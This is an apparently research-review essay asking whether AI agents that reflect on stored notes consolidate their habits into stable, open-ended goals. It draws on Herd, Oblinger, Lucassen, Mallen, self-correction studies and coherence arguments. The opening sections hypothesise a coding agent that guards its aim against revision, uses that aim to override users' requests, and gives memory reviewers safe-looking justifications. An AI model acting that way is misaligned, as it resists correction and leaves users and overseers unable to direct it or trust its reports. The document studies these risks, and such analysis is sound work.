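An agent might protect its main aim because small risks of losing it accumulate. Suppose the coding agent reviews its notes every week, and each review has a 5% chance of replacing that aim. The aim then has a 0.95⁵², or about 7%, chance of surviving a year. If the agent can cut the weekly risk to 0.1%, the chance rises to about 95%. An agent that wants its codebase to be in good condition next year could therefore achieve more by protecting the aim than by spending an extra evening on the code.

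After eight months, the agent might look through its logs and see that meeting deadlines and long-term health keep competing for the same hours. It might also find an old note about improving the documentation, which later revisions had dropped without explanation. It could then write "long-term health comes before deadlines" at the top of its self-description, add an instruction to check all future edits against that line, and keep a copy in another file. A later session could still overturn the ranking, but it would first read the ranking and the reasons for it.

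However, a sensible agent would want to be sure its priorities were right before making them permanent. Herd once hoped that an AI would preserve its goals as it understood them when it saw the need to protect them, which would have kept a well-behaved AI well behaved. He now thinks this is unlikely by default, because an agent that wanted to stabilize its goals would first examine them closely. It might then reinterpret them and make the new interpretation permanent.

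The shift depends on the agent having open-ended goals. If the coding agent only wants to get the release out by Friday, it has no reason to care what it will want in March. Herd suggests that an ordinary task could give the agent an open-ended goal, if the agent is told to pursue a goal to the best of its ability and decides that this requires making the goal permanent. That would be a strange way to read a request for a bug fix, but it is a more natural way to read an instruction that has no end, such as "keep this codebase healthy".

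The priorities the agent settles on don't need to be broad either. It could protect a list of exceptions, and its goals would then be stable under reflection without being unified.

One commenter on Herd's post asked whether an agent might change less deliberately, by stumbling on a sense of what it wants as its context changes and pursuing that from then on. The commenter expected the result to depend heavily on how the memory works and how far it lets a model drift from its original state. This seems right, since a service that rewrites the whole memory every night, for example, would make it hard to protect any particular sentence in it.

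Herd tried a version of this with Claude Opus 4.1, asking it leading questions about its goals in a hypothetical future. The model more or less spontaneously expressed an interest in preventing shifts in its own alignment, though it needed a lot of prodding to go deeply into the arguments. This single conversation shows that a model can come up with the idea of protecting its goals, but the model had no notes to protect and no work in which it could act differently.

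### What might stop an agent from changing its goals

Developers already train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to success. An agent that abandons its task fails, so this training should discourage it from changing goals. Herd replies that this pressure weakens as goal changes become rarer. Once the agent has stopped changing goals in training, there is nothing left to penalize, so it ends up with roughly enough inhibition to get through training. A stronger temptation after deployment could overcome that inhibition. The training also covers many kinds of tasks, so it teaches the agent to persist toward whatever goal it currently has. An agent that had adopted a goal of its own could pursue it just as persistently.

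A commenter thinks this underestimates how deeply training has shaped models to follow instructions, and compares that disposition to thirst, which people can question but can't decide to stop feeling. Herd replied that hunger strikers reason about their goals and act on the new ones, even though they are still hungry. Both can be right about the coding agent. Its pull towards the user's request would still be there in every session, and its note about long-term health would have to outweigh that pull each time. Hunger strikers also have a cause that matters enough to them to suffer for, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a language model.

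Developers could train agents not to reason about their top-level goals, for instance by provoking such thoughts during training and penalizing them. Herd thinks this might work if they did it thoroughly, but he doubts that competing companies will. The agent would also have to reason brilliantly about every system except itself, and the skills it needs to debug complicated software are much the same as those it would need to notice this gap in its reasoning. A single lapse might be enough to defeat the training if the agent remembers what it concluded.

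Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) likewise warns that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once before shared memory spreads it. But a note in memory will have much effect only if the harness retrieves it and later instances take it seriously while they have other work to do. It is reasonable to warn that one occurrence might be enough in the worst case, but that is a poor estimate of what usually happens.

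Reviewing memory updates is the most direct remedy for an agent whose weights are fixed. A separate model could check each proposed note against principles written by people and spend more effort on the important ones. Herd considers this cheap and useful, but he expects it to delay trouble rather than prevent it indefinitely. This is partly because of bugs and cost-cutting, and partly because a sufficiently intelligent agent would realize that something was checking its reasoning and might learn to offer safe-looking justifications. The coding agent wouldn't need to be deceptive. Almost any reviewer would approve the note "I protect the long-term health of this codebase," and the trouble would only appear months later, when the agent used it to justify ignoring someone's request.

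Finally, the agent might examine its goals and conclude that it should keep following instructions. Herd finds it plausible, though unlikely, that an agent would see no need to become more goal-directed, since doing whatever comes naturally at each moment is one way of setting priorities. He doubts that this would last, because some later task could demand a commitment that makes a goal permanent, and because customers want agents that pursue goals. But customers want agents that pursue the customers' goals, and an agent can persist at a task without having a goal that outlasts it. Herd doesn't give a strong reason why an agent should stop treating each new request as replacing the last.

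### Settling on the goals it was given

A settled goal may be benign. If the coding agent decided that asking before irreversible changes was its most important rule and protected that rule, its users would probably be pleased. Herd thinks developers might be able to get a similar result by training the AI mainly to follow instructions and then instructing it to help keep that goal stable.

Oblinger (2025), in *Deliberative Coherence*, gives a separate argument for expecting good results. A deliberatively coherent system can predict its own behavior, can change how it reasons to fit its explicit objectives, and will think through anything within its reach if the stakes are high enough. Oblinger conjectures that such a system's behavior will tend to match those objectives, because it will notice through deliberation where its habits depart from them and correct the habits.

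Oblinger and Herd agree that an AI able to understand and modify complicated systems will apply this ability to itself, but they differ about what it will change. Suppose the coding agent's self-description says to ask before irreversible changes, and the agent finds that it deleted a table without asking. On Oblinger's account, the agent treats the written rule as the standard and adjusts its behavior. On Herd's account, it might also wonder whether the rule really describes its goals. Oblinger's argument is therefore about making behavior fit existing aims, and it doesn't require the agent to form a new standing aim. If developers get the first such systems right, Oblinger expects them to correct any drift and stay aligned.

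The conjecture holds only if the system notices that an objective is relevant and its trained biases aren't strong enough to override its conclusions. It also predicts only that the system will pursue its stated objectives, whether or not they are good. When two of them conflict, as the coding agent's do, the conjecture doesn't specify which should take priority. Oblinger treats this as the central research question and also asks whether repeated self-correction would converge on the stated objectives, drift away from them, or lead to something else, such as accumulating power. *Deliberative Coherence* proposes studying these questions in simulated worlds with invented biology, where a model can't rely on remembered examples, but it reports no results.

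### An early test of stepping back

Before Herd, Lucassen described a more specific route from long tasks to reflection on values. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* starts from an ability called stepping back: abandoning an approach that no longer looks promising and returning to the goal it was meant to serve. Someone stuck on a proof may try another technique, try another lemma, or get a snack. An agent that never steps back will stay with one approach even when it is failing, but stepping back constantly would keep it from making progress on any approach.

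Lucassen's ideal rule can be written compactly. Let *a* be what the agent is doing and *a*\* what it would choose to do if it stopped to review its priorities. The agent should step back exactly when

*a*\* ≠ *a*.

Reviewing any earlier wastes time confirming the current plan, and reviewing later wastes time on a plan the agent would have dropped. The same rule applies when the plan is "do what the humans tell you". If reflecting on its values would make the agent stop obeying, then *a*\* differs from *a*, and under the rule, it should reflect. An ideal version of this skill would therefore prompt reflection in the agents whose good behavior depends on not reflecting, but not in agents that would still choose to obey after thinking it over.

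But an agent can't know *a*\* without doing the review, so it has to rely on signs that a review would be worthwhile. It learns those signs from things like failing proofs and broken builds. As a result, it may learn to recognize a hopeless debugging strategy without any sense that its deference to users is open to question.

Lucassen also argues that an AI built from conflicting heuristics will tend to resolve the conflicts when it reflects, and that people who do this often adopt a simple principle with extreme consequences. This is close to value systematization. He imagines giving GPT-4 a thousand cases in which helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict, and asking it to arrive at stable values. He expected the model to do very little in practice and often refuse to choose. He expected its conclusions to become strange only if someone forced it to choose.

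He had several doubts about the argument. All four of its steps must hold, and if each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. Claims that AI will need some humanlike trait before it can do useful things have also often been wrong. People are a counterexample too, since they readily rethink their approach to a stuck drawer or a failed recipe, yet spend years on projects they would abandon if they thought about them properly.

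In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues published preliminary tests of two risk factors: whether language models step back when a review would change their priorities, and how unstable their preferences are. Among the leading models of the time, larger and more capable ones stepped back more and had less stable preferences. The first result fits the premise that agents get better at moving between goals and subgoals as they get better at long tasks. The second is harder to interpret, because unstable preferences leave more for reflection to change but also mean that the more capable models were further from having settled aims.

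Herd considers this the most relevant experiment available when he was writing. Its main limitation, he says, is that it tested whether models handled a hierarchy of goals sensibly, without asking them to reason about their own top-level goals. It therefore supports the beginning of his argument but doesn't test the later premises. The models were also from the GPT-4 era, long before agents that work on a task for a day or more, so the trend may have changed in either direction.

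### What selection by training leaves out

Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) takes a very different approach. It predicts an AI's motivations from what training rewards, without asking what the AI thinks of them. The basic unit is a cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside the AI that influences its actions. As in shard theory, reward strengthens the patterns that led to it. To predict whether a pattern will survive, Mallen works out which actions it would cause and how far those actions would give it influence over the AI's later behavior. One possible measure of the influence of a pattern *p* in a context *c* is

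KL( π₋ₚ(· | *c*) ‖ π(· | *c*) ),

where π gives the model's action probabilities, π₋ₚ gives them with the pattern disabled, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A pattern is highly influential if disabling it would change the model's behavior a lot in many contexts. Consolidation would mean that a few broad patterns gained influence of this kind at the expense of narrow ones.

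Mallen gives the example of a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and for pleasing a model that grades its work. The agent could earn the maximum reward by wanting reward itself, or by wanting some distant outcome and behaving well to gain influence. It could do equally well with what Mallen calls a kludge, which is close to a stock of heuristics: a collection of narrower motivations, some active only in certain contexts, that jointly produce the right behavior. General motivations do better than a kludge when training keeps producing new situations for which the agent has no specific habit. But if developers use only a handful of reward schemes, a kludge may be enough. Mallen adds that narrow habits are also faster to apply. A very capable agent could therefore finish training without having reconciled its heuristics.

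The model largely leaves out what happens to them after that. In a comment accompanying the forum's decision to feature the post, Oliver Habryka noted that the model omits reflection, which he expects to be among the main things that shape the motivations of powerful AIs. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with a kludge might go on behaving well, or might reflect on its values, systematize them and end up with new, misaligned goals. A third suggested that a sufficiently self-aware AI might judge itself by its own standards and regard an outside reward as an attack.

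Mallen largely accepts the criticism. The original post already mentioned that long chains of reasoning, like the accumulation of human culture, could produce preferences quite unrelated to what training selected. In May 2026 he wrote that reflection and deliberation might even be the main cause of AI motivations. He also expects something like cultural evolution among AIs once they are coherent and stable enough, but he thinks current AIs tend to become incoherent in very long contexts, as errors accumulate instead of getting corrected. If so, an agent could have good reason to reflect on its goals and still be bad at retaining its conclusions.

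The selection model can also help explain why an agent would start reflecting. Redwood Research suggests that an AI trained to seek reward may find that seeking it makes little sense once training is over. For example, a coding agent that had learned to please a grader would have no grader to please when working in a company. It would then have a practical reason to ask what it was trying to achieve, even if it had no preference for order or habit of questioning its users.

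Selection also continues after the weights are fixed, because people can choose which notes to keep. If the note about long-term health makes the agent argue over two-line patches, an engineer will probably delete it. A note that changes the agent's behavior in ways nobody minds or notices could stay for years.

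## The case that reflection stays shallow and changes little

Reflection can unify a coding agent's habits only if the agent finds something in its logs that it hadn't already concluded, acts differently as a result, and keeps doing so when a different user makes a different request. Skeptics doubt each of these steps. They claim that reflective text mostly repeats or confirms what the model has already written, that a diagnosis often fails to change the next attempt, and that a model can describe itself coherently while its behavior still depends on the prompt. Human writing is full of people reconsidering things, so a model trained on it can easily write "wait, let me check" without checking anything.

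### Rechecking that mostly confirms

Reasoning models, which write out long working before giving a final answer, often keep going after they first reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this extra text. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and had another language model mark every line that proposed an answer. They counted the text between one proposed answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

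These figures are weaker evidence against reflection than they seem, because many of the first answers were right, and a good check of a right answer should confirm it. The method also doesn't count rethinking as reflection if it happens before the first proposed answer. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is more worrying.

Reflections were useful as training data. Kang and colleagues made six training sets with equal amounts of text by cutting solutions off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth proposed answer, then trained two smaller models on each set. Models trained on the six-answer set were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the one-answer set, but almost all of the gain came from better first answers. Including more examples of successful self-correction didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. So training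 the coding agent on its own reflections might change its first reactions, even if the reflections had no effect when the agent wrote them.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, into 17 categories to see what kind of reflection models do. The model often checked its work for errors, but it rarely asked why an attempt had failed or changed its strategy as a result. When DeepSeek-R1 rechecked its finished answers, it fixed only five wrong ones, all by correcting the format. A second model, QwQ, fixed none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

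The same researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself. They cut the text off after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with examples, to explain why it had failed, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy. The model then solved 43 of the 62 problems. A plain second attempt would probably have solved some of them, since all 62 started as failures. Still, the result suggests that the models could reflect more usefully than they did without such prompting. For a coding agent, the harness usually supplies the prompt for reflection. A specific question such as "why did you delete the table in March but wait in April?" might produce a real diagnosis, where "review your notes" might produce a shallow summary.

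Reflection may also get worse as a model keeps writing. *FoE* (2026) compared the first solution a model wrote with the later ones in the same answer. In one small Qwen model, reflections were 62.5% less frequent in the last solution than in the first, and they were also less complete and less deep. The later solutions also contained many fake corrections, in which the model changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic.

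### Diagnoses that don't change the next attempt

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) tested whether a model's criticism of its own work improves its next try. They asked eight models to write trick questions like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5.) Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't be copied from a published test. In each of 64 sessions, a model wrote four questions, explained why the rejected ones had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again.

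The share of valid questions rose from 0.230 to 0.441. But 484 of the 567 failed retries had the same kind of fault as before. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a famous riddle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that it wasn't in the existing tests. On the retry, it justified the choice again and resubmitted the riddle.

A few kinds of fault were very common, which accounts for much of the 85% repeat rate. If the failed retries had drawn their faults at random from the observed mix, about 75% would still have matched, so the models repeated themselves somewhat more than chance would predict. Asking for a replacement without giving any advice worked about as well as giving the model its own keywords or step-by-step instructions. An explanation of the failure worked somewhat better on average, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant in six of the eight models. Much of the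 improvement therefore probably came from trying again. Language models also judged the questions, and they agreed only moderately with human coders.

This experiment took place within single sessions. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, came closer to stored reflection. They assembled 1,821 recordings, annotated with what had gone wrong, of agents working on tasks such as text adventures, simulated housework and travel planning. They asked two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, whether each recording contained a failure, where it occurred and what caused it. More than 90% of the time, both models were right about whether there was a failure, but they got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of recordings.

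Huang and colleagues then gave agents a recording of one mistake to learn from, followed by up to nine recordings without that kind of mistake, and put them in a situation where they could make a similar one. For errors made in a single step, agents avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time if the model's diagnosis had been fully correct, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. Agents whose model had found the step containing the error avoided the mistake slightly less often than the rest.

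Accurate reflection therefore seems to help, but it is uncommon. The lessons also faded as unrelated recordings accumulated, and many were too specific to use elsewhere. In the text adventures, when the lesson came from a different part of the task and the test followed immediately, every agent with a memory scored lower than an agent without one. Under the consolidation view, an agent's conclusions should become broader over time, but these agents wrote something more like "in this project, ask before deleting tables" and then applied it in the wrong place.

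*Agent-Reflex* (2026) found that two well-known methods of learning from written reflections, Reflexion and ExpeL, did worse on the longest tasks than the same model without them. The paper's explanation is that the model writing the critique is the one that failed, so the critique can only be as good as that model's understanding of the situation. A coding agent that doesn't know which tables the billing system needs won't find out by thinking about its character.

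### A tidy self-account and many characters

A model's description of itself may be a poor guide to its behavior, even when the description is clear and sounds sincere. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 25 models how far they agreed with statements about their preferences, then gave them scenarios based on the same statements. Across four personality traits, the models' self-reports poorly predicted what they did.

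Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and genders, then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but it was also the least accurate and most confident of the six when it saw the answers without any background. This suggests that we shouldn't mistake fluent self-criticism for good judgment. However, the study used very few texts, and each session started afresh, so it doesn't show whether the model would improve if its self-criticism were stored for later sessions.

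An older idea could explain why a model's self-description doesn't match its conduct. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, compares a chatbot to an improvising actor who hasn't settled on a part. Many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the model maintains a distribution over them that narrows with each new word. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) keeps this account and adds that the default character may be a helpful assistant, though users can prompt a vast variety of others.

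On this view, the agent has no single core of values for reflection to unify. When the coding agent writes "I protect the long-term health of this codebase", it is continuing in the role of a conscientious engineer. An impatient manager's request the next morning might bring out a character who cares mostly about shipping on time. The agent doesn't need to reconcile the two characters' values because it never plays both at once.

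Under the same theory, however, an agent without a core could become consistent by reading a self-description file at the start of every session. If earlier text narrows the range of characters, the file would narrow it in much the same way each time. The agent's consistency would then depend on the file and might disappear if someone deleted it, but until then the file could affect everything the agent did. Developers also train current models to keep to an assistant character, so the range may already be narrower than it was in 2023.

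### Whether newer models still reflect this way

The studies by Kang, Chen and Weatherhead used models from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that the problem persists. In *TuringSpace*, they tested models on visual puzzles that people solve by clicking and dragging, and analyzed 293 failed attempts by three recent open-weight models, whose full reasoning outsiders can read. Each failure came from one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen, and in 68% of these attempts the belief appeared within the first two steps.

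The models questioned the wrong belief in 89.4% of these attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its first idea. The models also defended their mistakes with invented evidence. They described details that weren't on the screen in 74% of the attempts, and did so more often when they had found the right solution and rejected it.

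But the sample included only failed attempts. It left out any in which a model noticed its mistake in time and solved the puzzle, so the 7.5% doesn't estimate how often reflection works. Ding and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did. Going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 29.6% to 74.4% and that of GPT-6 Astra from 67.2% to 83.2%, though it made little difference to Gemini 3.8 Flash. More reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more rechecking, but these gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that the extra text is empty.

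Whether rechecking helps seems to depend heavily on whether the model can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. On logic puzzles, where a proposed solution is easy to check against the stated conditions, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. The gains were much smaller on difficult expert questions. In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and did worse. Shallow reflection may therefore replace the first answer for no good reason instead of confirming it.

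We can't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than a stronger one, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to see. However, that comparison included models as old as GPT-3.5. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the newer MiniMax-M2 checked its work more effectively than DeepSeek-R1, but still seldom examined the causes of its mistakes.

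Training can also improve reflection. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to criticize and revise their answers using stated principles and compared them with models that were only prompted to do so. Even when both versions revised an answer, the trained version won 55% to 83% of comparisons on held-out principles, depending on the model. This is more relevant to an agent's values than another mathematics result, because the models had to apply principles rather than find the correct number.

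What a model writes may also be a misleading guide to what it has corrected. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into models' working and found that the models sometimes reached the correct final answer without mentioning the error. A coding agent could likewise change a habit without writing anything insightful about it.

The finding still holds in a weaker form. Recent models often fail to act on their own doubts, at least among the open-weight models whose reasoning researchers can read in full. But better prompts, training and tasks with checkable answers all make a large difference.

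### From wrong answers to conflicting aims

None of these experiments followed an agent's values over months of work. Most tested whether a model could correct a mistake within one session, and even *BenchTrace* was about avoiding mistakes in tasks. Researchers have directly tested a separate question, whether reasoning makes a model's preferences more consistent.

The results probably apply best to the factual part of self-reflection. The coding agent can check its logs to see whether it deleted a table without permission, much as a model can check a solution to a logic puzzle. But it can't learn from a log whether deadlines matter more than caution. If models reflect worst when they have nothing to check against, an agent's conclusions about its ultimate aims may be especially arbitrary.

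Poor self-correction is a reason to distrust an agent's conclusions, but it isn't much of a reason to think the agent won't reach any. A model that fails to correct a sum still has an answer, though a wrong one, and an agent could likewise settle on a poorly justified aim. Its habits can consolidate into that aim even if the aim doesn't summarize them well.

### Glib summaries that an agent obeys

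Shallow reflection could therefore still unify an agent's behavior. Suppose the coding agent glances at its logs and writes "I protect the long-term health of this codebase" because that is the kind of thing good engineers write. It hasn't noticed any conflict between its habits or thought about what the sentence implies. But if it rereads the sentence every session and obeys it like any other instruction, one broad aim will have replaced its three habits.

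Shallow reviews might even help preserve the aim. If the agent tends to confirm its first conclusion, each review will probably approve the sentence again. The agent may also produce its own evidence. After a month of restructuring modules because of the note, its logs will be full of restructuring, which looks like proof that it cares about long-term health. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a mistaken generalization influences the agent's behavior and the agent then writes the same mistake into a new generalization. The paper doesn't treat this loop as inevitable. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) likewise found that agents tend to follow stored records of earlier work, so flawed records can harm later tasks.

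The main evidence that reflection changes little is that agents often ignore their own summaries. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with agents' memories. Performance usually fell sharply when they emptied the detailed records of past successes or swapped in irrelevant ones, but it often barely changed when they corrupted the short lessons drawn from experience or replaced them with meaningless symbols. The pattern also appeared in GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

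In one system whose memory contained only short lessons, removing the lessons reduced success, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols made little difference. The agent apparently benefited from having something in that part of its input, regardless of the content. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to the lessons being vague, and partly to models relying more on the immediate context or already being able to do the task.

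This is a serious problem for the idea that an agent will obey a glib summary, because such summaries are usually vague. But the experiments measured success at tasks, and an agent can often succeed while ignoring a lesson it doesn't need. When the agent's habits conflict, its existing knowledge may not favor either action, so a note about priorities could have more influence. A self-description at the top of every session may also influence the agent more than a lesson fetched from memory. Agents that can edit their self-descriptions can help to test this.

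The summary would have to be broad enough to cover several habits and specific enough to follow. The note about long-term health may be too vague to follow. "Never leave the code worse than you found it, whatever the deadline" is no more profound, but the agent could follow it on the night of a release.

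## Whether a more consistent agent is a more goal-directed one

The consolidation view depends on reflection making an agent's choices more consistent, and on greater consistency making the agent pursue goals. The second step needs an argument, even though people who keep reversing their own decisions rarely achieve much. A clerk who stamps every form in the same place is perfectly consistent but may not care what happens to the forms.

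Whether a more consistent agent is more goal-directed depends largely on what consistency means. Economists and philosophers often call an agent consistent if nobody can exploit it by offering it a series of choices. Under a newer definition, from research on how language models can improve without outside feedback, an agent is consistent if each of its behaviors is easy to predict from the others.

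### Trades that go around in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an analysis by Katja Grace for AI Impacts, gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. The agent starts with an apple and $20, and it will pay $1 for any swap it likes.

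| Swap | Fruit afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Apple for quince | Quince | $19 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | $18 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | $17 |

The agent has its apple back and is $3 poorer. It liked every swap, so it will make the same swaps again, and after six rounds it will have $2 left.

A coding agent can waste its own time in the same way. The coding agent described earlier ranks deadlines above asking, asking above cleaning up, and cleaning up above deadlines. If each change of plan takes an hour, it might plan to ship tonight, decide to clean up first, then decide to wait for the engineer's permission, and after three hours return to its plan to ship tonight.

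An agent that sticks to one ranking of its options avoids this, because a ranking has no circles. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. The usual proposal is that it should choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and *u* says how much the agent values each one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet four conditions:

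- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of some third option replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

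Many people in AI safety have argued that a very capable agent won't keep throwing away things it values, so it will meet the consistency conditions and therefore maximize expected utility. They add that such agents tend to gather resources and resist being shut down. If all of this held, it would come close to proving that consistency leads to goals.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the theorem as one answer to why we should expect agents to maximize utility. It also describes the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. An agent with three options at each of 20 decisions has about 3.5 billion courses of action to compare. A real agent could at most remove the inconsistencies that take little computation to find, such as a plan that leads back to where it started.

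### Any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection. Any behavior at all maximizes some utility function, so the conclusion of the argument rules nothing out. Let *h* be a complete history of what an agent sees and does, and let *h*\* be the history it actually produces. Now define

U(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent always gets the highest possible score. This works for a robot that twitches at random and for a coding agent that deletes a table one evening and waits for permission two weeks later. It even works for the fruit trader, who may value histories with a lot of swapping in them. AI Impacts accepts Shah's point that coherence in this sense is compatible with any behavior and so can't imply goals.

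The obvious repair is to let utility depend only on outcomes, such as the fruit and money the trader ends up with. The circle of swaps is then a plain loss. But this repair assumes that the agent cares about outcomes, which is most of what the argument was supposed to show. Defenders can instead support that assumption by pointing to training. Developers reward agents for results such as passing tests, and an agent that goes around in circles earns less reward. That seems to me a good reason to expect agents to care about results, but it doesn't depend on the money-pump argument.

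In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied to Shah that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on others an observer could invent to fit its behavior. The trader wants fruit and money, so trading in a circle leaves it worse off, even if we could later write down a function that fits its trades.

This is a good answer for a trader whose wants we know, but it is harder to apply to a language model because we often can't tell whether a habit expresses a preference. The coding agent's tendency to ask first might be only a response to seeing a deletion command. If so, the agent loses nothing it values when the tendency gives way to a deadline, and no one can exploit the inconsistency. AI Impacts likewise limits coherence arguments to entities with preferences that their own choices could thwart. A set of heuristics may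 not qualify until something, perhaps reflection, has turned them into preferences.

### Agents that can't rank everything

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, reviews the theorems that AI safety writers cite and finds that none of them proves the claim that the argument relies on. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only what an agent believes, not what it wants. Money pumps could connect the four conditions to losses, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

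Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, and adding a small bonus to one option shows which. If someone is indifferent between two $10 pots, they will choose the first once we add a dollar to it. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If so, they have a preferential gap, which makes their preferences incomplete.

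The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents. Here is a version for the coding agent, with three possible releases:

- A: release on Friday, fully tested.
- A−: release on Friday with one test skipped.
- B: release on Monday after a proper clean-up.

The agent prefers A to A−, and it can't rank B against either. It first chooses between keeping A and giving it up for a later choice between B and A−. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may give A up. At the later choice, it doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may take A− and end up with a release it likes less than the one it gave up.

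But the agent doesn't have to choose this way. Thornley proposes a rule under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less than that option. Having given up A, the agent can't take A−, so it takes B. This violates none of its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B. Thornley shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which choices are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices and take them into account. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps for all four conditions, but Thornley points out that those for the three other than completeness assume completeness.

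An agent can only follow this rule if it remembers what it turned down, so a written memory lets a coding agent follow it. A simple note could be enough, such as "gave up the fully tested Friday release for the clean-up". The note would prevent the loss but would not resolve the conflict between deadlines and clean code. Stored reflection could therefore make an agent harder to exploit without consolidating its goals.

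The rule works less well when the future is uncertain, as it usually is at work. If the clean-up turns out to be impossible on Friday morning, leaving only the release with the skipped test, the rule forbids the one useful thing the agent can still do. Thornley would say that the agent loses out because it didn't know what was coming, not because its preferences are defective. That's fair, but an agent that often lacks foresight would still have a reason to want something better than the rule.

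Gaps in an agent's preferences can also mislead people who study it from the outside. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a fully rational agent to choose between options that can't be compared can make it look only partly rational. If a tester made the coding agent choose between B and A a hundred times, its picks might look like confusion.

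### Gaining by filling the gaps

An agent that already avoids losses may still have reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such an agent can often expect to do better, by its own standards, if it fills them. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier, but changed his mind when a colleague pointed out that the parts of such an agent could make contracts with each other.

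In one example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both of them like it. Together they behave like one agent with incomplete preferences.

| Utility to | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto, choosing the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

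Suppose that over 100 evenings David and John would have had mushroom 30 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 40 times. Under the agreement, ten mushroom evenings become anchovy evenings and ten anchovy evenings become pepperoni evenings, which leaves 20 mushroom, 30 anchovy and 50 pepperoni. David's total utility rises from 200 to 210 and John's from 210 to 220. A pair that keeps making such deals will end up with one complete ranking of pizzas.

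The coding agent's habits are a little like John and David. The agent might reject one change out of caution and another out of tidiness, and end up with code that is worse by both standards than an available alternative. When it reviews its notes, it could write down which habit gives way in which kind of case, and how often. Avoiding such outcomes is a much more practical motive for consolidation than a taste for order, and it answers part of Ruthenis's question about why an agent would ever replace its values.

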